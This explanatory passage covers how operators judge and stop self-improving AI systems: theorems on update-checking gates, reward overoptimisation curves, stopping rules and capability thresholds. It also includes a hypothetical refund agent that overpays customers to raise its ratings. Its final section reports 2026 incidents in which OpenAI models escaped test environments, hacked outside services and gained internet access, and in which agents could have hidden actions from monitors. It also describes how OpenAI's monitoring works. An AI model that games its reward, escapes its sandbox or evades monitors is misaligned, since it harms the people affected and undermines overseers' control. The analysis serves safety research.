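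The shop could separate the three with copies of one agent that start out identical. Each copy would receive the same number of equally long notes, and the shop would measure *p*ₜ after every update with its fixed test conversations. Only the content of the notes would differ:

| Notes the copy receives | If forgetting is the cause | If selection is the cause | If lost conditions are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
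| Delivery questions, with no refunds | *p*ₜ falls | *p*ₜ holds | *p*ₜ holds |
| Approved 200-dollar refunds that earned better ratings, with the approval recorded | *p*ₜ falls | *p*ₜ falls | *p*ₜ holds |
| Approved 200-dollar refunds that earned no better ratings, with the approval left out | *p*ₜ falls | *p*ₜ holds | *p*ₜ falls |

More than one cause may operate at once. In that case, the fall in the first row would measure the effect of forgetting, and any further fall in the other rows would measure the added effect of selection or lost conditions. The same three sets of notes could also be used as training data to test changes in the weights, where forgetting may well matter more than in memory.

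## Can an automatic check decide which updates to accept?

Even if the shop knew why its agent was getting worse, it would still have to judge every new version. An agent that changes weekly, or whenever it saves a note, soon produces more versions than staff can review, so an operator will want software to decide which ones to accept. The software could be a set of tests, or a second model that reviews the first one's changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no such software can be right about every update if an update may be any program. They then worked out which restrictions on updates change that result.

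The formal setup treats an agent, with its weights and code, as a program. Each program has a true score, which represents what the operator cares about and may be impossible to calculate. An update is an improvement if it raises the true score. The automatic check, called the gate, reads the old and new programs and must always finish with an answer of "accept" or "reject". It is *sound* if every update it accepts is an improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

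The theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that does the opposite

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a candidate program that works like this:

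1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept this very candidate as a replacement for the current agent.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can carry out the first step, giving the gate a copy of its own code, even though this looks circular.

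The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, the shop could give an agent a score of 1 if it would stay within the 50-dollar limit in every possible conversation and 0 if it wouldn't. No gate could be both sound and complete for that score either.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can decide in every case whether a program has it. "Better than the current agent" is such a property. The newer proof adds a method for constructing an update that defeats a given gate.

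They also show that no software can do the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, even if it can read the program that generates the list. That program can put a trick candidate first, followed only by copies of the current agent. The trick candidate outputs 0 if the software picks it and 1 if the software doesn't. Picking it is therefore a mistake, and so is rejecting it, because it is then the only improvement on the list.

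### Random, hidden and human gates

No gate that flips coins can keep its error rate to a third or less on every update, even though the trick candidate has to predict the gate's answer and coin flips make that harder. Suppose a gate could, and that it flips ten coins. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of flips and give the more common answer. That program would be right about every update without using chance, which the theorem rules out.

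Keeping the gate's code secret prevents an attacker from writing the trick candidate, but that candidate still exists and the gate would still be wrong about it. Moser and colleagues therefore say that secrecy defends against a specific attacker but doesn't repair the guarantee. In practice an operator cares about the updates that actually arrive, so the defence may be worth having. It weakens with use, though, because whoever proposes updates can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions or from a reviewer's comments.

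The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. That isn't evidence that people judge updates well.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility result depends on letting programs run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting how many steps each program may take in a test, how many proposals the gate tests, and how long it waits for each proposal. The gate then runs every proposal and picks one that does better than the current agent within the time limit. This procedure always finishes. If each test is limited to one minute and there are 1,000 proposals, the tests take at most about 17 hours.

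The trick candidate no longer works, because it has to run the whole search inside itself. That takes longer than the time limit for a single test, so the candidate times out and scores 0. The limits can differ between updates, but the gate must be able to calculate them beforehand.

This guarantee covers only the *bounded score*, the score a program gets within the limit. If the shop cuts off each test conversation after 20 messages, its gate can assess those messages correctly and still accept an agent that gives in to the customer at the thirtieth.

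### Three good approvals and a worse system

Moser and colleagues also prove that each update in a series can raise the bounded score while the true score falls. This can happen with six tasks, where the true score counts every task the system solves and the bounded score counts only those it solves within the time limit.

| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
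|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. The automatic check counts the gain but not the loss, because the system was already too slow at the second task to get credit for it. Every approval is correct by the check's own measure, and nobody is trying to game it.

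Comparing each version with the original would expose bio-creep, but it doesn't help here because the measured score never falls. The third update beats the original by 3 to 0.

Whether the system has become worse depends on what the operator needs. For a car's emergency brake, a late answer is worthless, so the measured score is what matters and the updates are improvements, but for a report that someone will read the next morning, the system has lost half its ability.

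Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine approvals and occasionally testing with a longer one. A limit long enough for the slow answers would give 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the operator could restore the original version if anyone had kept it. The interval between long tests determines how much the system can lose before anyone notices. If a similar system had 200 tasks and the operator ran the long test after every ten updates, it could lose ten tasks between tests.

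The longer test also has a limit, and the same kind of drift can happen beyond it. The paper leaves open how fast drift can grow if the proposals adapt to the testing schedule. For example, a learner that had learned the schedule might get worse at slow tasks in the weeks between long tests and recover before the next one. Testing at random times would presumably make that harder.

### Gates that demand a proof

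An operator can also keep soundness and give up completeness by accepting an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of *axioms*, statements it takes as given. These describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, and the utility it is supposed to maximise, which accounts for the resources used in computing. The search looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds one, the machine switches.

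Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search and perhaps finding a better change later. A proof that changing the code now is better therefore also shows that the machine shouldn't wait for an alternative. Some proofs may be easy. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of part of the proof search, which is clearly worth the moment it takes. The machine may even replace its rule for approving changes, but only after proving that this is worthwhile too.

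The machine is sound because every step of a proof has to follow from the axioms, so its proofs are only as reliable as the axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the shop's axioms stated that customers will always behave as they did last year, the machine could prove that a change is worth making, and the change would fail as soon as customers behaved differently. The proof also depends on the utility that someone wrote down, so a machine told to maximise customer ratings might correctly prove that it should refund more than 50 dollars.

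Schmidhuber accepts that such a machine must also ignore real improvements it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. This follows from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, the gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose every real improvement had a proof that the gate would accept. A program could then list all improvements by going through every possible proof. A candidate that certainly scores 1 improves on exactly those programs that score 0, so each of them would eventually appear on the list as something this candidate improves on. To find out whether a given program ever outputs 1, one could run it until it either did so or appeared on the list. That would solve a version of Turing's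 halting problem, which no procedure can solve. The gate must therefore miss some improvements, and it must miss infinitely many, because a finite number could be added to the list by hand.

This doesn't tell an operator how many *useful* improvements the gate would miss. Schmidhuber argues that results like Rice's matter little to a machine with a limited lifetime, because they concern infinitely many possible inputs and it will meet only a limited number of events. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make proofs easier to find, and he grants that a real machine can't use an improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has. The refund agent has a more basic problem, since nobody could write down reliable axioms about customers.

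### A finite amount of risk for an endless series

Most gates rely on statistics and accept some errors. The BAC policy limited the rate of bad approvals but not their lifetime total, because a lifetime limit would soon have blocked almost every update. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tries to calculate how severely limiting total bad approvals conflicts with accepting updates.

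Let *r*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts update number *n* if that update is unsafe, and *u*ₙ the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

- The sum of all the *r*ₙ is finite, so the expected number of unsafe approvals stays limited even if the updates never end.
- The sum of all the *u*ₙ is infinite, so the gate never stops letting useful updates through.

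To meet the first condition, the gate has to get stricter over time. It could allow a risk of 1/4 for the second update, 1/9 for the third, 1/16 for the fourth and so on. But a stricter gate also rejects more safe updates. Scrivens proves that if the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1 (in this example, *p* is 2), the sum of the *u*ₙ is finite, and the system almost certainly stops improving at some point. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the gate measures.

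The two conditions don't always conflict, however. If the risk shrinks more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²), its sum is still finite, but a good enough gate can keep accepting useful updates forever. Scrivens acknowledges this exception, which makes "impossibility" too strong a word for the general result. In every case, though, there is still a limit on the number of useful updates within any given number of proposals.

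For one million proposals and a total risk of 1, the calculation goes like this:

1. The gate gives each proposed update a number. For unsafe updates these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For safe updates the average is 1, so the *separation* between the two curves is 1.
2. The best possible gate accepts every update whose number is above some threshold.
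3. It should spread the risk evenly, because each additional bit of risk in the same round lets through fewer extra safe updates than the last. Each update therefore gets a risk of one in a million.
4. An unsafe update gets a number above 4.75 about once in a million times, so the threshold is 4.75.
5. A safe update reaches 4.75 only if it is 3.75 standard deviations above its own average. The chance of that is about 0.0000872, or 1 in 11,500.
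6. One million times 0.0000872 is about 87.

The gate can therefore accept at most about 87 useful updates out of a million proposals. Adding proposals raises this limit surprisingly little, since it is already 33 for 10,000 proposals and 55 for 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the separation. The same calculation with other values gives:

| Separation | Chance that a safe update passes | Useful acceptances per million |
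|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 in 640,000 | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 11,500 | 87 |
| 2 | 1 in 340 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 25 | about 40,000 |

An operator can often increase the separation by testing more. If the overlap comes from random measurement error, averaging nine independent measurements cuts the error to a third, which raises the separation from 1 to 3 and the ceiling from 87 to about 40,000. More testing helps much less if safe and unsafe updates have similar true values on whatever the gate measures.

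The calculation also counts each proposal twice, as an unsafe update when adding up the risk and as a safe one when adding up the benefit. If only 1 per cent of the million updates are actually unsafe, the gate can accept one in 10,000 of the unsafe ones, and the expected number of unsafe approvals is still only one. At a separation of 1, that looser threshold would let through about 3,200 useful updates. If 99 per cent were unsafe, the gate would probably let through no more than one useful update.

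### Do proofs of safety escape the ceiling?

Scrivens concludes that operators should build gates on *verification*, meaning mathematical proof that an update is safe, because the ceiling applies only to gates that classify updates by their features. The evidence comes from the same theory paper and a companion, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), both written by Scrivens alone. The theory paper is labeled a preprint, and neither paper mentions peer review.

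Review would be useful because one appendix of the theory paper concludes that an infinite sum is finite from a bound that grows without limit. The figure of 87 doesn't depend on that step, and anyone can check it with a table of the normal distribution.

The proposed verifier starts from a system that has passed a safety test by some margin *m*, such as a simulated robot that always stays at least a distance *m* from obstacles. If *L* is the most that the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in its parameters, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* can't cause a collision in the situations tested. In one experiment *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so the verifier accepted any change smaller than 0.0073.

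This rule is hard to reconcile with the impossibility result's assumption that unsafe updates can occur wherever safe ones do. The verifier works because there is a region around the starting point that contains only safe updates. A classifier with access to all the parameters could learn the same rule, "accept if the change is smaller than 0.0073", and it would make no errors either. Scrivens argues briefly that safe and unsafe updates overlap and refers to an appendix for the full argument, but that appendix covers other matters. The assumption is more plausible for gates that receive only a rough summary of each update. On that reading, how much information a gate has about the system matters more than whether it uses proof or classification.

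The comparison between the two kinds of gate is also uneven because the updates differed in size. Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 useful updates with about 500,000 for the verifier. In the robot experiment, the verifier accepted all 500 updates because they were tiny. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million updates of the size the classifiers had to classify, which were about 30 times larger.

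Accepting many small updates may not improve the system much, because it can't leave the safe region. When Scrivens used the region as efficiently as possible, performance rose by about 3 per cent before the system came close to the region's edge. To go further, the operator has to calculate a new region around the new version, and each new region depends on an expensive safety test that covers only a limited set of situations.

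Scrivens tried this repeatedly, with mixed results. For a simulated arm with no obstacles, the margin roughly doubled over ten rounds while performance improved. With obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the safe region became so small that progress nearly stopped. In one of five runs with obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe updates out of 400, although its error rate was supposed to be zero.

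For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens could only estimate *L* from samples, so the verifier could not prove that an update was safe. It approved 151 of 200 training steps without a full safety test. A test with 50 prompts then rejected 20 of the other 49 steps, and the paper lists the final model as not safe, with a score of 0.98. For small controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated *L* mathematically, and the verifier made no errors. But the safe region shrank from 0.009 for the smallest controller to 0.00003 for the largest, which suggests that the method would allow only tiny changes to a large model.

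### What the theorems mean for ordinary engineering

A worst-case theorem shows that a gate must fail on some update, but not how often such updates occur. The shop's gate could be right about every version the shop ever produces. Moser and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that self-improvement is impossible, or that nobody can build useful gates for restricted systems.

Software engineers have worked under Rice's theorem for decades. For example, many programming languages have a type checker that rejects any program that might add a number to a name. It also rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and the programmer rewrites them. People accept this because a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes, while a wrong acceptance could do far more harm. The two errors are often similarly unequal for an operator limit. The shop loses a week's improvement if its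 gate wrongly rejects a new version, but it may lose a good deal of money before anyone notices a wrong acceptance.

An operator can also avoid needing an automatic check that judges every possible update correctly, since no such check exists. If the payment software enforces the 50-dollar limit, the shop only has to check that software, which is short and doesn't learn. Limiting what an update may change has a similar effect. If retraining could only choose among 20 approved replies, staff could read all 20.

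These methods work for limits that can be written as simple rules about single actions. They don't work for goals like "treat customers fairly" or "be a better agent than last week", which are the kind operators most want an automatic reviewer to judge. For those, the shop has to rely on tests with a limited number of conversations of limited length. So if a supplier claims that its reviewer will catch every bad update and pass every good one for an agent that can write and run its own code, the supplier is either wrong or talking about a bounded score. The shop should ask what the bounds are and how often anyone tests beyond them.

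## When should training stop, and can that point be fixed in advance?

An operator who can't rely on a gate to judge every update can also stop making updates. The shop could retrain its refund agent for some months and then freeze the best version, which would at least end any erosion caused by retraining. It would still have to decide when to stop. The Two-Gate rule limits how many edits a learner can accept but doesn't set a stopping date, and the standard method in machine learning depends on a measurement the shop doesn't have.

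### Ordinary early stopping

The standard method is *early stopping*. Suppose the shop trains a network to sort complaints by topic, using 9,000 complaints that staff have labelled, and keeps another 1,000 aside. After each pass through the 9,000, an engineer measures the error on both sets. The error on the training set keeps falling, but the error on the other set falls from 20 to 10 per cent over eight passes and then starts to rise, because the network has begun to memorise its examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new complaints. The engineer waits a few more passes to check that the rise isn't due to chance, then restores the version from the eighth pass. The shop could set this rule before training began, even though nobody knew then that eight passes would be best.

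This works because staff labelled the 1,000 complaints correctly, so the error on them measures what the shop cares about. The refund agent's held-out conversations are scored by customer ratings instead, which keep rising as the agent overpays. Early stopping can detect when a system has learned its examples too closely, but not when the examples reward the wrong thing, because the training and held-out sets then have the same fault.

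### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, a robot's objective covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation service value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

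Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and nothing can fall below zero. The starting values are invented, but the rest follows from the constraint:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
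| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers should stop training at the third row, but the score they are watching keeps rising until the last row, where the service is worse than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem is stronger. Pick any level of value, however terrible. If an omitted attribute can fall low enough, the robot will eventually bring the person's total value down to that level or below. The theorem needs these conditions:

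- The objective stays the same and omits at least one attribute that the person cares about.
- The robot optimises completely, so its score either approaches the highest possible value or grows without limit.
- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less value for the resources it uses.

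The theorem's requirement that optimisation be complete matters most for deciding when to stop. A robot that stops partway may do a lot of good, but the theorem does not establish how far it can safely optimise.

An objective can also go wrong when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct everywhere except at one intermediate stage, where it gives a reward one-twentieth the size of the reward for reaching the real goal. Reaching the goal also commits the agent to a very long wait elsewhere, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate stage. For the shop, a good rating may be such a stage on the way to gaining a repeat customer.

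Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The designers could forbid the robot to change any attribute omitted from its objective, so that every gain in its score would be a real gain. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. Or a person could check the results regularly and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for almost no gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. But if it reduces an attribute only when doing so improves its score, the person can do better by always rewarding the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value gained per unit of resource.

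In the example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). The sensitivities start at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are rewarding the right things. In the third row, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop or change the objective. This stopping condition is exact, but to apply it they have to know how much well-being is left, and they omitted well-being because they couldn't measure it. The remedy also requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react, a requirement Wiener set for machines in 1960.

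### Curves of over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train a language model to score well with it. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models as proxies.

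They then increased the pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the one they started from. True reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising, and these formulas fitted the true reward well:

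best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

For best-of-n, the best stopping point is *d* = α/(2β). Suppose α is 2 and the operator believes that β is 0.5. The operator then stops at *d* = 2, expecting a true reward of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. If β is really 1, the true reward at that point is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0, the same as with no optimisation. Stopping at *d* = 1 would have given a reward of 1. The operator would be choosing from about 147 answers when 6 would have been best.

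With the reinforcement-learning formula, the best *d* is e^(α/β − 1). For the same α, that is about 20 if β is 0.5 but only 2.7 if β is 1. An operator who assumed β was 0.5 when it was 1, and so trained to a *d* of 20, would get a true reward of about −20. The constants for the two methods aren't comparable, so this example shows only how much more an error in β can matter with this formula.

An operator who is unsure about β can stop early as a hedge. Stopping best-of-n at *d* = 1 gives a reward of 1.5 out of a possible 2 if β is 0.5, and the full 1 if β is 1. The operator can also learn about β along the way. The two curves differ by only 0.125 at *d* = 0.5 but by 0.5 at *d* = 1, which careful human ratings might detect before the operator goes further. So the stopping point can be forecast to some extent, as long as the curve keeps its shape and someone pays to measure the true reward.

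Operators often add a penalty on KL divergence to training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, making training level off sooner without improving the true reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on their settings. A KL budget that suits one method also can't be carried over to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

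When a system keeps adapting, the operator has to measure *d* from the original model, just as the BAC policy had to compare each update with every earlier version. Suppose the shop lets each weekly version move 0.5 from the previous week's, using the same proxy, and the moves add up in one direction. With an α of 2 and a β of 0.5 in the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks after four weeks and is back at zero after eight, although no week exceeded its budget.

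### Does the amount of data tell an operator when to stop?

Some developers now train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with this method, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

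Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tried to calculate the right budget from the amount of data. Let *K* be the largest KL divergence the operator permits and *M* the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, and the largest gain anyone can achieve grows roughly in proportion to

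√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

A set of *M* comparisons gives information about at most 2*M* answers. Training can move a policy towards the best of those, but the comparisons can't guide it any further. The operator should therefore set *K* at about log(*pM*), where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data justifies raising *K* by only 2.3.

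This would let the operator fix a stopping point in advance from a number they already have. But *p* is a simplification, and nobody can look up its value. The proofs also leave a wide range. With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 0.01, the theorem guarantees that well-chosen comparisons can support a *K* of about 2, and rules out any benefit from raising *K* beyond about 8.7. For best-of-n, that range runs from 20 answers to about 16,000.

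In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the people, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its judgements. The predicted curve accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward when the labels were error-free, and about 95 or 96 per cent when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm.

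However, Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true reward. Their results therefore support the prediction of how *high* the peak is for a given amount of data, but don't test whether an operator could have used log(*pM*) to decide where to stop. They leave tests with human preferences, and with actual training of the language model, for later work.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

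Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule that never lets true reward fall, provided that the operator knows how wrong the proxy might be. It relies on a geometrical picture of training:

1. Every policy takes each action in each state with a certain frequency, and later steps count for less. These frequencies make the policy a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action.
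2. A reward function is a direction in that space, so the difference between the proxy and the true reward is an angle.
3. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Training moves straight towards the proxy until it reaches a side, then turns and slides along it.
4. Before the turn, true reward rises as long as the proxy is less than 90 degrees away from it. After a turn, training may be heading away from the true reward even though the proxy's score is still rising.

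Suppose the operator knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. True reward can't fall while that sum is below 90 degrees. The operator can apply this limit by measuring the proxy's gain per unit of movement and stopping when it drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. That threshold is 17 per cent of the fastest rate when θ is 10 degrees, 50 per cent at 30 degrees and 87 per cent at 60 degrees, so training on a bad proxy should stop very early.

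The rule stops training at the first step that *could* lower the true reward, given what the operator knows. If the rate of gain declines steadily, as it should in most training methods, no other stopping point in the same run has a better worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this cautious rule in small invented environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so in most of them the operator would have lost nothing by ignoring the danger. The rule prevented every such fall but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it when avoiding a fall is essential.

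The operator also has to know the angle θ. Overestimating it only makes training stop too soon, but underestimating it can be as bad as training without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. The method also needs the frequency of every action in every state, which for a language model could only be estimated roughly from samples.

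### Can anyone locate the breaking point beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, at least for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. They first observe that a trained system never quite satisfies its objective, because it has limited capacity, learns from finite data and stops before reaching the best possible result. The objective also never quite matches what the developer wants.

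The effect of strong optimisation then depends on how often this gap takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are rarer than extremely good outcomes, more optimisation keeps helping. If they are more common, the highest-scoring systems are mostly those with the largest gaps, and true value can fall, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues argue that the developer can't write the true goal as a formula, so no one can know the distribution of the gap or the point at which more optimisation starts to lower true value.

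Other researchers proved the results about extreme values for particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, and those results only suggest a general pattern. The last step of the argument isn't a proof either, because people can judge whether an outcome is good without a formula for goodness, and an operator can use those judgements to estimate a curve like Gao's or an angle like Karwowski's.

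Their argument is much stronger against extrapolation. Suppose one possible answer in 100,000 gets an excellent score from the proxy but would be a disaster. If people check 1,000 ordinary answers, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing such an answer. If the system then picks the best-scoring of 100,000 answers, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the candidates include a disastrous one. Measurements made under light optimisation can therefore look reassuring but provide almost no information about heavy optimisation. The Gaussian model of Aouad and colleagues excludes this problem by assumption.

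*Take Goodhart Seriously* gives good reason to doubt any forecast of the breaking point that rests on ordinary samples alone, but it doesn't prove that the point is impossible to locate. Karwowski's guarantee is compatible with this, because it assumes the operator knows θ, and the dispute is over whether anyone does.

An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting how large the gap can get. For example, the shop could use payment software that blocks large refunds. It may still train for too long, but it will lose less money as a result.

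Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to set a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. Both would reduce the risk, but a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't calculate how large a margin is enough. For simplicity, Maier and colleagues also leave out how a system changes its own data once people use it. In an adaptive system, those changes could move the breaking point during training.

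### Stopping at a level of capability

Developers of the largest models tie their written rules mainly to capability. A *capability threshold* describes a dangerous ability that a model might develop, and the developer commits to certain safeguards, or to a halt, when a model reaches it. Testers only have to find out whether the model has that ability, which they can do without defining the true reward.

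A model may pass a danger threshold before its developer finds out. Suppose the developer tests the model every four weeks and needs two weeks to analyse the results. The model could then be over the threshold for six weeks before anyone knows. If the capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in that time, so the developer should act when a test shows 79 per cent of the threshold level. If it doubles every two months, the developer should act at 62 per cent. This safety margin depends on a growth rate that may change, and it does not protect against a sudden jump in capability.

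A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because the testers may not have found the right way to elicit the capability. The model could later cross the threshold without any further training if someone gives it better tools.

Tests can also miss kinds of failure they weren't designed to detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it, then used the failures to build new tests. The company found the problem because people were using the model, and an operator can't set a threshold for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

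### Developers' rules and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused work in the research clusters where its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

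OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began. The company had to halt internal use of its models as well as training. The July break-out happened during a test, so a rule that covered only training would not have stopped it.

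OpenAI had stated part of its reason for the August pause in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached it. Chief executive Sam Altman also cited a commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace the company's ability to keep models safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That commitment predated the pause but included no measurement, so careful people could disagree about when it applied, and OpenAI could have invoked it a month earlier or later without breaking it. In September, the trigger was the incident itself.

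OpenAI's newer rule for alerts is much more definite. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Software inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes possible concerns to automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up.
3. Safety, security and research teams examine any likely breach of a critical security boundary.
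4. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Its main strength is that the last step defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty, so nobody has to prove that there is danger. Its weakness is a delay of up to an hour, during which the refund agent would handle about 60 conversations. At 50 dollars each, the shop could lose at most 3,000 dollars. A model that can break into other companies' systems might do far more damage in an hour.

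OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, and outsiders learned of some of them late. It disclosed only on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

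The conditions for resuming were looser than those for stopping. In August, OpenAI cleared its paused workloads one at a time as they met new security requirements. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", but the company didn't specify how much. Before the October restart, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes.

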